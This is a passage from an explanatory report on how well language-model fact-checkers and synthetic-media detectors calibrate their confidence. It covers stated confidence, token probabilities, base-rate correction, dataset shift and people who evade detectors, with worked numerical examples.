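These losses are so large because the uncertainty scores are poor at picking out the wrong claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six scoring methods and used the best one. On a measure of how well scores find errors, that method reached 0.238 for Gemma, while random scores got 0.138, roughly the share of claims that were wrong (about one in seven). To make four answers in five free of errors, four-fifths of the correct claims had to be deleted. Better scores would keep more of the correct claims under the same guarantee.

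Another language model, GPT-4o, produced the labels, so the 80% is the chance that GPT-4o would label what remains as error-free. Any mistake that GPT-4o consistently fails to detect will pass through the filter, and the guarantee will still hold.

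## Are the confidence levels of language-model fact-checkers calibrated?

Fact-checkers built on language models depend on the same kinds of uncertainty scores that limited the conformal filter. In most recent tests, the fact-checkers' confidence is too high, although it usually helps somewhat in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On some tasks it is too low, and the same model can be overconfident or underconfident.

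### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the developer prompts the model for a one-word verdict on the bridge rumour, they can add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "false". If "False" has a probability of 0.70 and "false" has 0.12, the class probability is 0.82. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of "true".

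A token probability is the probability a model assigns to a word after a particular prompt. Many commercial models don't provide it. It is also a less useful measure of confidence if the model writes out its reasoning first. For example, if a model is checking a claim that a bridge has collapsed and has already written that the bridge is still standing, the probability of "false" as the next word will be close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

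Token probabilities also lose much of their calibration when developers train a model to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The average expected calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.193 after the training, and to 0.220 in the chat format that most people use. Better formulas can recover some of the loss. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) substantially improved calibration by comparing two likelihoods so that errors common to both cancel out. But in languages with little training data, every method the paper tested ranked claims poorly, so even well-calibrated numbers were of limited use.

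The developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model. But the model produces this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may reflect how people write about certainty more than how often such answers are right. The number also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models rated the same answers again with equivalent prompts, and between 4% and 9% of the ratings moved from one side of an 80% threshold to the other. In the worst cases, the number hardly varies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that Apple's on-device model stated about 99% confidence on average, with an expected calibration error of 70 points. Its AUROC was 0.47, so the small differences between its numbers did not separate right answers from wrong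 ones.

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. This measures how stable the answer is. Like an ensemble, it fails when every answer contains the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues sampled three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake on four of the nine questions that DeepSeek Flash got wrong, and on two of the eight that Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong. With three extra answers, the agreement score can take only four values, so many answers tie.

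Finally, a separate verifier can judge the answer, such as a second language model, a database or a trained combination of signals like the one in R2VC. The result measures whether the answer passes that check, and a second language model may share the first one's mistakes. Abbasli and colleagues used questions built around common misconceptions to test a method in which one model cross-examines another to expose contradictions. With the older model GPT-4o, cross-examination had a calibration error of 0.112, compared with 0.412 for confidence stated claim by claim. With Mistral 7B, its error was 0.997, so a verifier that works for one model may not work for another.

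### A missed document does not lower the confidence

A language model that checks claims against search results computes its confidence from the documents it is given, so it cannot directly account for documents the search missed.

Suppose a system finds the decisive page for 80% of claims and judges 95% of those claims correctly. For the rest, it finds pages that look relevant but don't settle the matter, and it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 86\%$. If it states 95% confidence in every verdict, it is overconfident by 9 points on average, but by 45 points on the claims where the search failed. Recalibration would lower the stated confidence to 86% for every verdict, which removes the average error but leaves the system 36 points overconfident on the claims where the search failed.

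*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested calibration on a related task, answering 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. Six models answered each question three times with only the necessary documents and three times with the whole archive. With only the necessary documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time, but its confidence averaged 98.5%. With the whole archive, its accuracy fell to 78.9%, yet it still stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Among answers for which it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and its accuracy 95% with only the necessary documents, compared with 93.5% and 89% with the whole archive.

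Whether Sol used up its search budget was a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. Sol was right in only 11 of the 25 cases (44%) where it ran out of budget and had to answer, compared with 88% of the cases where it answered freely. Yet at least 20 of those 25 forced answers must have had a stated confidence of 90% or more, since only five of all its answers had less. A developer could use such facts about the search in a recalibration map, which would then lower the confidence for claims that Sol is more likely to get wrong.

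This is a small study by one author, and its automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full archive came with a confidence of at least 80%, but the share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring. The design also can't show whether a model missed a document or misread it.

### Combining the signals

Each signal fails in a different way, so researchers have tried combining them. Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*. They had GPT-4 write an analysis of political statements from LIAR, a widely used collection of short statements with truth ratings, and then rate each one from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They took ten ratings and used their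 average distance from 50 as the sampled confidence. They also asked GPT-4 how sure it was. The calibration error was 0.260 when they asked this in a separate step and 0.313 when one prompt asked for both the rating and the confidence. The best combination of sampled and stated confidence reduced the error to 0.076.

The average distance from 50 measures how extreme the ratings are, not how well they agree. Ten ratings of 95 give a distance of 45, and so do five ratings of 95 and five of 5, even though the ratings in the second set contradict each other. Even with the randomness set to zero, when the ten ratings should hardly differ, the sampled confidence had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.139 at the normal setting. Most of its calibration therefore seems to come from how extreme the ratings are. The sampled confidence also had a Brier score of 0.291, which is worse than the 0.25 that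 a constant 50% would get.

A more elaborate combination appeared in January 2026. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, estimate how reliable a model's verdict would be before it searches for anything, then use the estimate to decide whether and how to search. Their certainty score comes from the verdict token. If $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the total probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" and "false", then

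$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two most probable tokens give the same verdict} \\ |p_T - p_F| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line can produce a certainty of 1 for a verdict that is close to a coin toss. For example, a model might give 0.30 to "True", 0.25 to "true", 0.23 to "False" and 0.22 to "false". The totals are 55% for true and 45% for false, but the certainty is 1 because the two most probable tokens both mean "true". If the same 55% and 45% fell on only two tokens, the certainty would be 0.10. With more spellings, the two most probable tokens could belong to the verdict with the lower total. Such cases are probably rare, since models usually put most of the probability on one token. But the rule also leaves many claims tied at the maximum, which makes it harder to choose which of them to check.

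The final certainty score is the probability that the verdict is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so it isn't itself a probability. A model that gives "false" a well-calibrated 82% gets a certainty of $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$. The subtraction happens to help with overconfident models because it lowers their scores.

The consistency score tests the model's reasoning. The model writes several rationales assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. Another model, trained to detect contradictions between texts, compares every pair of rationales from the two sets. The consistency score is 1 minus the average probability of a contradiction. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the correct answer will write that Canberra is the capital under both assumptions, so its rationales agree and its consistency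 is high.

Vague rationales don't contradict each other either, so the formula gives them a higher score. Wang and colleagues expect the opposite. They expect an uncertain model to hedge, for example by writing that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and to score lower because the two sides don't clearly oppose each other. A model will also keep a firmly held misconception whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false. A model that obeys the instruction to argue each side will contradict itself even if it knows the answer, so the score partly measures obedience.

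Despite these flaws, the combination improved calibration in every test. Wang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower one, so a certainty of 1 and a consistency of 0.6 give 0.75. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the expected calibration error with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23.53 points for stated confidence to 12.91 for the combined score. On HoVER, whose claims require several pieces of evidence, it fell from 39.37 to 20.76 with GPT-4o mini. These reductions are large, but errors of 13 and 21 points are still too big to treat the combined score as a probability. The comparison also leaves out the easiest alternative, recalibrating the stated confidence with Platt scaling. If stated confidence is far too high, almost any method that lowers it will reduce the error.

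The certainty and consistency scores are more convincing as a way to direct the search. If both are high, the system answers from memory, and if both are low, it searches at length. If certainty is high but consistency is low, it searches for evidence on the points where the model's rationales conflict. On SciFact claims in this third group, the targeted search reached a macro-F1 of 0.66, against 0.58 for a long untargeted search. With GPT-4o, the whole system scored 0.76 on HoVER's false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, an earlier system that used stated confidence to decide when to search. But the reported calibration errors apply to the verdict from memory. The verdict can change after a search, so a user would need a new confidence score for it.

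### Confidence in the model's own answers

A fact-checker usually asks the model to rate a verdict it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's confidence by showing each model the same answer either as its own earlier response or as something the user had written. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". Attributing the answer to the user reduced the average calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively, without retraining.

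The size of this improvement is partly due to the test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question in turn. Three of the four are wrong, so an ideal model's ratings would average 25%, and anything that lowers confidence is likely to help. A fact-checker rates one verdict, which may be right 80% of the time, and the same change of wording could make it too cautious. The change takes so little effort that it is worth trying, but developers should test it on their own claims.

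Meyer and colleagues had each model rate only the answers it had chosen, and got a much better result. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 99 trivia questions and stated their confidence in each answer. Their Brier scores were 0.042 and 0.049, whereas constant forecasts equal to each model's accuracy would have scored 0.083 and 0.074. Their AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise, but they are enough to show that stated confidence can be informative.

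The way a developer asks a model for its confidence can change the size of the calibration error, and perhaps whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. When DeepSeek Flash rated its finished answers in a separate step, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the error. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was considerably less well calibrated on logic problems after solving them.

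Faulty labels can also make a model look overconfident when it isn't. Automatic scoring put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, because it rejected answers such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". After Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose to 91% and 92%. If a study hasn't made such a check, a reported gap of 4 or 5 points between confidence and accuracy may be due to labeling errors.

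### Checking against a database

The most independent kind of verifier works without a language model's opinion. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, extract checkable claims from a model's answer, such as the formula of a compound, and look them up in chemical databases. The trust score is the share of claims that pass. Its expected calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. Platt scaling reduced the trust score's error to 0.060, though it might have reduced the stated confidence's error too.

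When the verifier found a wrong claim, it gave the model the correct value and prompted it to answer again. This cut the error rate for formulas from 22% to 4%. The correction worked at least 80% of the time for every type of claim, so the results depended mostly on how many errors the verifier caught. It caught 82% of the wrong formulas but only 19% of the wrong formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is. It caught almost none of the wrong formulas from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model wrote them with subscript characters that the verifier couldn't read.

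A database can also be the wrong standard. A simple version of the check flagged 116 values of another property, the band gap, as errors. In 107 of those cases, the model had given the correct experimental value, while the database held calculated values, which tend to be lower. Rumours are also hard to check this way, because an answer with a single checkable claim can only get a trust score of 0 or 1, and no database covers events from the same morning. The approach suits claims about chemical formulas, official statistics or the dates of past events. For other claims, the system has to use one of the weaker signals.

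### EDB-Bio and training for calibration

Igoe and colleagues found an error that seems to be in the opposite direction. In their test, called EDB-Bio, a model reads a biological hypothesis and the results of up to 16 related experiments, then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis might be that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The label comes from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which the model doesn't see. The test was built so that half of the hypotheses are true.

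Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their probabilities were too low, and their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

All the models also overreacted to new evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured this by revealing the evidence one result at a time and comparing each change in a model's probability with the change that the outcomes justified. The untrained open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, changed its log-odds about eight times too much. The frontier models overreacted less than this but more than the best trained version. A fact-checker with the same fault would change its probabilities too much whenever a new article appeared, even if they were about right on average.

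Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 to state better probabilities. Training for accuracy rewards a model only for the right verdict, so its stated probability has no effect on the reward. They instead used a proper scoring rule, which rewarded each stated probability with 1 minus its Brier penalty. They also trained a version that returns a probability directly, as a conventional classifier does, by minimizing log loss. This classifier had the best Brier score, at 0.177, and the best AUROC, at 0.820. The versions that wrote their probabilities as text were better calibrated, with a smooth calibration error of 0.032 against the classifier's 0.066. Platt scaling came close to the trained models on calibration, but it never changes the ranking of claims.

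The classifier still overreacted to new evidence, even though its overall scores had improved. Each change in its log-odds was more than twice as large as it should have been. If an experiment moved its probability from 30% to 60%, the outcomes would have justified a move to only about 42%. The best version that wrote its probabilities as text had nearly stopped overreacting.

Training that rewards a model for calibration can stall if the model starts out with too narrow a range of confidences. The training works by reinforcing the confidences that earn higher rewards. If the model almost always writes 95%, it rarely produces 60%, so training has few chances to reinforce that answer where it would earn more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes first training the model on examples with a suitable spread of confidences,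 and only then rewarding it for calibration.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to new subjects by training the classifier on two areas of biology and testing it on a third. The classifier stayed calibrated, still using a sensible range of probabilities, but it lost much of its discrimination, the ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Its Brier performance was 70% of the fully trained version's on drug responses and only 26% on genetic associations.

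The transfer of calibration may not show that the model learned something general, because half of the hypotheses are true in all three areas. A constant 50% would be perfectly calibrated in each area, and a model that had only learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would also appear to transfer well. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the result. A developer who trained a fact-checker on health claims therefore could not rely on its probabilities for claims about elections, especially if false claims were more common there. The fact-checker would probably also rank the election claims less accurately.

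### The newest models

Few tests cover the models released in the autumn of 2026. The most relevant is *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026), in which models judged whether each of 9,852 texts, most of them written by language models, contained a certain kind of error. Some errors contradicted known facts, and others contradicted a source that the model could read. The study tested GPT-6 Sol, which stated its own probabilities, and five "decision models", which return only a label and its probability.

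GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate judge for three of the five kinds of error, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. It stated a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna, a small model that Liu and colleagues used as a decision model, and between 4 and 12 points for the other four models. Luna did worst when it compared a text with its source. Across all its verdicts with a confidence between 55% and 95%, it was right less than half the time, so reversing those verdicts would have made them more accurate.

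The confidences still helped distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones. For the decision models, a correct decision had a 67% to 73% chance of having a higher confidence than a wrong one. When Liu and colleagues passed the best model's least confident decisions to another model, accuracy, averaged over texts with and without errors, rose by 2 to 3 points for three kinds of error and by less than a point for the other two.

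*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states chance-level confidence.

The best evidence on Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra models concerns measurements rather than verdicts. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) had models run simulated physics experiments, estimate a quantity and state a margin of error. In tasks where the simulator they used to interpret the data left out a physical effect, most models' errors were larger than their stated margins. When Claude Opus 5.5 missed the true value, its range was narrower than its bias in 81% of cases. Fable 5.2's and Astra's margins were no wider, but their errors were 70 to 100 times smaller, largely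 because they detected that something was missing and changed the experiment. Their margins were large enough to cover their errors because their estimates improved, which is encouraging but doesn't show that either model would lower its confidence in a wrong verdict.

### Why the direction of the error changes

Part of the disagreement between EDB-Bio and the other studies is over the meaning of "underconfident". Igoe and colleagues call a model underconfident if it sets the probability of a hypothesis too low. Suppose a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% chance of being true, and 30% of them are. Its class probability for "true" is 20 points too low. But a fact-checker would turn the 10% into the verdict "false" with 90% confidence, and that verdict would be right only 70% of the time, which makes it 20 points overconfident. Whenever a class probability is below 50% and too low,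 the resulting verdict is overconfident.

The models may also have given low probabilities because most drugs don't affect most genes, so a randomly chosen hypothesis of this kind is usually false. In EDB-Bio, however, half the hypotheses are true. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to assume a starting probability of 50%, calibration improved modestly, but the ranking got worse. A wrong assumption about the proportion of true hypotheses therefore explains some of the error, but not all of it.

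The difficulty of the task explains much of the rest. A model that states about the same confidence on every question will be underconfident on easy ones and overconfident on hard ones. Sánchez also gave several models a simple quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and stated 97.9% confidence on average. On the financial questions, even when it was given only the documents it needed, it stated 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Its confidence was nearly the same on both tasks, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz only because the quiz was easy. Fable 5 was also right on 97.1% of the quiz but stated only 89.3%, so it was underconfident there, and it was slightly overconfident when it had to search the full archive.

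Liu and colleagues found that differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in their decision models' overconfidence, while differences between models accounted for 15%. A newsroom therefore can't infer much about a model's calibration on rumours from its good calibration on trivia.

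## What happens to confidence when events, base rates or opponents change?

A newsroom can calibrate a classifier on its own rumours, but next month's rumours will differ from last month's. A new event brings names, places and wording missing from the training data, so the scores may separate true rumours from false ones less well. A change in the base rate, the share of rumours that are true, can make every probability too high or too low even if the scores still separate true from false as well as before. People who want a false item to pass or a real one to fail can search for cases that the classifier gets wrong, so its past error rate no longer applies to the items it receives.

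### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a share $\pi$ of claims is false. For a claim with score $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid s)}{P(\text{true} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{false})}{P(s \mid \text{true})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right depends only on how false claims and true claims score. If that stays the same while the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, only the last fraction changes, so

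$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the claims are false, and it labels a claim "false" with 90% confidence. The odds that the claim is false are then 9 to 1. If only 5% of the claims in a newsroom's stream are false, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19, which lowers the odds for this claim to 9/19. That is a 32% probability of being false, so the claim is more likely to be true.

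Counting claims gives the same answer. Suppose 18% of false claims and 2% of true ones get this score. In a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, 90% of the claims with this score are false. In a stream of 10,000 claims, 500 of them false, 90 false claims and 190 true ones get this score, so 32% of the claims with this score (90 of 280) are false. For a claim in that stream to have a 90% chance of being false, its score would have to correspond to a 99.4% chance on the test set.

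On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.94 from every claim's score. It therefore changes the offset in Platt scaling but not the slope or the ranking of claims. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it has no offset. With three or more labels, the developer multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that label's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

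All of this assumes that the items within each class look the same as before, which is often doubtful. The true claims in a fact-checking archive are mostly ones that seemed suspicious enough to check, while most true posts on a platform are mundane. If only 0.1% of the true posts in the stream got the score above, instead of 2%, about 10 true posts would have that score, along with the 90 false ones. The probability that a post with that score is false would still be about 90%, so the "corrected" 32% would be far too low.

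The newsroom also has to know the new base rate. It can estimate the rate by labeling a random sample, but the estimate is rough when false claims are rare. If 20 of 400 sampled claims are false, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 3.3% to 7.6%, so the corrected probability could be from 23% to 43%.

Another method needs no new labels. Suppose the classifier flagged 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones in testing, and now flags 13.5% of the stream. Simply counting the flags would overstate the problem, because most of them are false alarms. But if both rates still hold, the base rate is

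$$\pi' = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 5\%$$

This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the false-alarm rate in the new stream were really 9%, the classifier would flag 12.55% of claims and the formula would give 3.6%.

### New events and topics

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is false does not. In news, that chance changes too, because the same sentence, such as "The bridge is closed", can be false on Monday and true on Tuesday.

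Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differ from the training data. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but the error rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best under distortion. Most methods were still confident about images unrelated to the training data.

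Those networks tended to be overconfident from the start. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar data, so recalibration raises their confidence. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 80% but it is right 88% of the time. Recalibration raises the 80% to 88%. If a new event then lowers the accuracy to 80%, the original score is right and the recalibrated one is 8 points too high. Similarly, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of the model EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of distortion.

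In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or country, because artificial distortions may not resemble real changes. Ensembles of models adapted from large pretrained ones were the best calibrated overall. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set helped most, apparently because the calibration map then learned to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer has to decide which matters more. In tests on cloud-covered satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that ensembles still left large calibration errors, while temperature scaling left the error essentially unchanged, at 0.403 compared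 with 0.400.

There is less evidence on text, but it is consistent with this. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user supplies. Its calibration error was 0.020 when it sorted short Portuguese requests by intent, 0.087 when it judged whether Portuguese news articles were fake, and 0.162 when it predicted fact-checkers' ratings of political claims in the LIAR2 dataset. Its most confident verdicts on LIAR2 had an average confidence of 82%, but 60% of them were correct.

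Brom and Weigang also show that a classifier can perform very well until the source of its articles changes. They trained an open model, Laya, on the same Portuguese news collection, and it classified about 98% of held-out articles correctly. Removing the punctuation from those articles cut its accuracy by 34 points. Fake articles in the collection contained more quotation marks and exclamation marks, and the model had learned to rely on them. A test set from the same source has the same pattern, so measuring accuracy or calibration on it would not have revealed the problem. When they retrained Laya on text without punctuation or capitals, it classified about 93% of such text correctly, so most of the signal was in the words.

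Even a small loss of accuracy can put a newsroom below the standard it has promised. Brom and Weigang chose a confidence threshold for Jev on an intent task in English so that at least 95% of the verdicts above it would be right. Accuracy above the threshold was 96.2% in English, a margin of only 1.2 points. With the same threshold and task in 51 other languages and regional versions, accuracy was at least 95% in 8.

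Developers can look for such failures before release by training a misinformation detector on earlier articles and testing it on later ones, as *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) does. Like splitting PHEME by event, this usually gives worse results, but they are closer to what an editor will experience. A test on a new subject also needs a realistic base rate, since a balanced mix of labels may have made calibration seem to transfer in EDB-Bio.

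### Claims less than a day old

The correct label for a breaking news claim may not be available yet. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built RealTiCheck, which searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to judge the results, and combines those judgments into a verdict of supported or not supported. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. They also hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and compared the system's verdicts with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

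The fact-checkers had only the evidence available at the time, so the study measures agreement with careful early verdicts, some of which may later prove wrong. Suppose fact-checkers eventually reverse one in ten of their first-day verdicts, whether or not the system agreed with them. A system that matches 95% of the first-day verdicts would then match only 86% of the final ones ($0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1$). A developer who calibrates on first-day labels should say so, because readers will probably take the system's stated confidence as the chance that the claim is true.

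RealTiCheck has an adjustable threshold for how much of the evidence must support a claim. With the threshold at 75%, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" labels. At 25%, it missed fewer supported claims, and its F1 for that label was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, its F1 for that label was 0.87. These are good results for such recent claims, but they measure how well the system recognises supported claims. A newsroom worried about false rumours would also need its error rate on the other claims. F1 also depends on the base rate. On a day when 71% of claims were supported, a system that always answered "supported" would score 0.83.

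The evidence threshold isn't a probability, and three supporting articles out of four meet it just as well as thirty out of forty. Early articles often repeat one original report, so the three may amount to a single source. On the benchmarks, Arya and colleagues improved macro-F1 by 19.1% by keeping only relevant documents from mainstream news, but in the first hours of an event, such a filter might leave very few documents to judge.

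### Detectors and unfamiliar pictures

For classifiers that detect synthetic media, a new generator is the equivalent of a new event. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, took a detector trained on face swaps, fitted a recalibration map on six familiar generators, and applied it unchanged to 21. The average calibration error was 0.033 on generators where the detector separated real from fake well (AUROC above 0.85), but 0.451 where it did so poorly (AUROC below 0.60).

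About 100 labelled frames from a generator were usually enough to reduce the calibration error to between 0.03 and 0.05, however poor the detector was. An earlier version of the study had found that labels couldn't repair the weak cases, but Biswas traced this to a fault in how the calibration measure handled tied scores. If the detector can't tell a generator's images from real ones, though, the repaired detector gives nearly every image the same probability of being fake, close to the share of fakes in the sample (83% in this test).

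Authentic pictures can also be unfamiliar to a detector. In April and May 2026, Blachez and colleagues tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the Iran war for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The detectors labelled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 cases (13.3%). ScamAI was wrong on six of the 15 photographs (40%), ZeroGPT on three and AI or Not on one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can mislead a detector, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features.

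With so few photographs, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for ScamAI's false-alarm rate runs from about 20% to 64%, and even Hive's rate could be as high as 20%, although it raised no false alarms. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of 45 images, but 30 of those 45 were versions that NewsGuard had edited with AI, some only lightly, and the tools may use different thresholds for calling an edited photograph synthetic. The two tools without false alarms also missed the most heavily altered images. Sightengine caught only five of 15. The audit gives inconsistent figures for Hive, reporting its result both as nine of 15, which is 60%, and as 73.33%.

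Still, a false-alarm rate near 13% would make a flag much less reliable. Suppose 5% of the war pictures that a newsroom receives are synthetic and a detector catches 80% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, 68% of its flags would be correct, but with 13.3%, only 24% would be. The base-rate correction wouldn't reveal this drop if the newsroom used the 2% measured on ordinary photographs, because authentic war pictures don't look like the authentic pictures in that test.

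Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, found the opposite weakness in three other public classifiers, which rarely flagged real images but missed many fakes. Most of the test images were faces, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier study. Together, the two studies show why a vendor's single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a classifier handles a particular kind of picture.

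### People who look for the errors

People who spread false claims can adapt to a classifier. The Reuters Institute reports a test in which Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tried to make the AI-text detector Pangram fail. Pangram labelled 86% of 588 AI-written samples as human.

The samples behind that 86% were chosen to be difficult, so it isn't Pangram's ordinary error rate. But the ordinary rate is also wrong for texts from people who try to evade detection. Suppose half the texts that an editor checks are AI-written, and the detector normally misses 1% of those and never flags a human text. About 1% of its "human" verdicts are then wrong. If every AI-written text were as difficult as Mantzarlis's samples, 46% of "human" verdicts would be wrong. If one in ten AI-written texts were that difficult, about 9% would be. To choose between these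 figures, the editor needs to know how many writers are trying to evade the detector, and can't learn that from any calibration set.

Mantzarlis considers Pangram "probably a pretty solid tool" at scale but worries about its use in individual cases. Trusting it more at scale is sensible when few authors have a reason to evade it, as when a publisher surveys thousands of old articles. Once a survey has consequences for the authors, evasion could cause it to undercount AI-written articles as well as misjudge individual ones.

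Opponents can also exploit false alarms. People who shared Hive's result for the Netanyahu video did this, perhaps without knowing the result was wrong. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can try several detectors and publish only the result that suits them. In NewsGuard's audit, at least six of the 15 authentic photographs received a false verdict from at least one tool. A reader who sees one screenshot needs to know how many tools the person tried, because even a well-calibrated percentage loses its meaning when it was picked from several.

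### Repairs that need old labels

If the mix of topics has changed but each topic behaves as before, a developer can reuse the old calibration set by weighting it. Each old claim $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

so claims of a kind that has become more common count for more. Take the earlier classifier whose verdicts at 90% confidence were right 96% of the time on politics and 80% on health, and suppose the calibration set has 800 political claims and 200 health claims. The unweighted map turns 90% into 92.8%. If the new stream is one-fifth politics and four-fifths health, political claims get a weight of 0.25 and health claims a weight of 4, and the map gives 83.2%, which is right for the new mix.

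Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the result depends mostly on the 200 health claims. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 1,000 weighted claims are worth only about 308 unweighted ones. For real text, the developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to distinguish old claims from new. Weighting also can't help with an event that has no counterpart in the old data, since there are no relevant claims to weight.

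### Repairs that need new labels

Online recalibration updates the map as new labels arrive and discounts old ones. In each confidence bin, the developer keeps a count of right and wrong verdicts and multiplies both by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 before adding the latest batch. Suppose accuracy in a bin suddenly falls from 95% to 75%, and each batch has the same number of labels. After three batches, the estimated accuracy is about 90% if $\lambda$ is 0.9 and 85% if it is 0.8. With the lower value, the estimate adapts faster, but it relies on fewer labels and is therefore noisier when nothing has changed.

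Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, applies a similar idea to prediction sets. It adjusts the error level $\alpha_t$ used for each new claim:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

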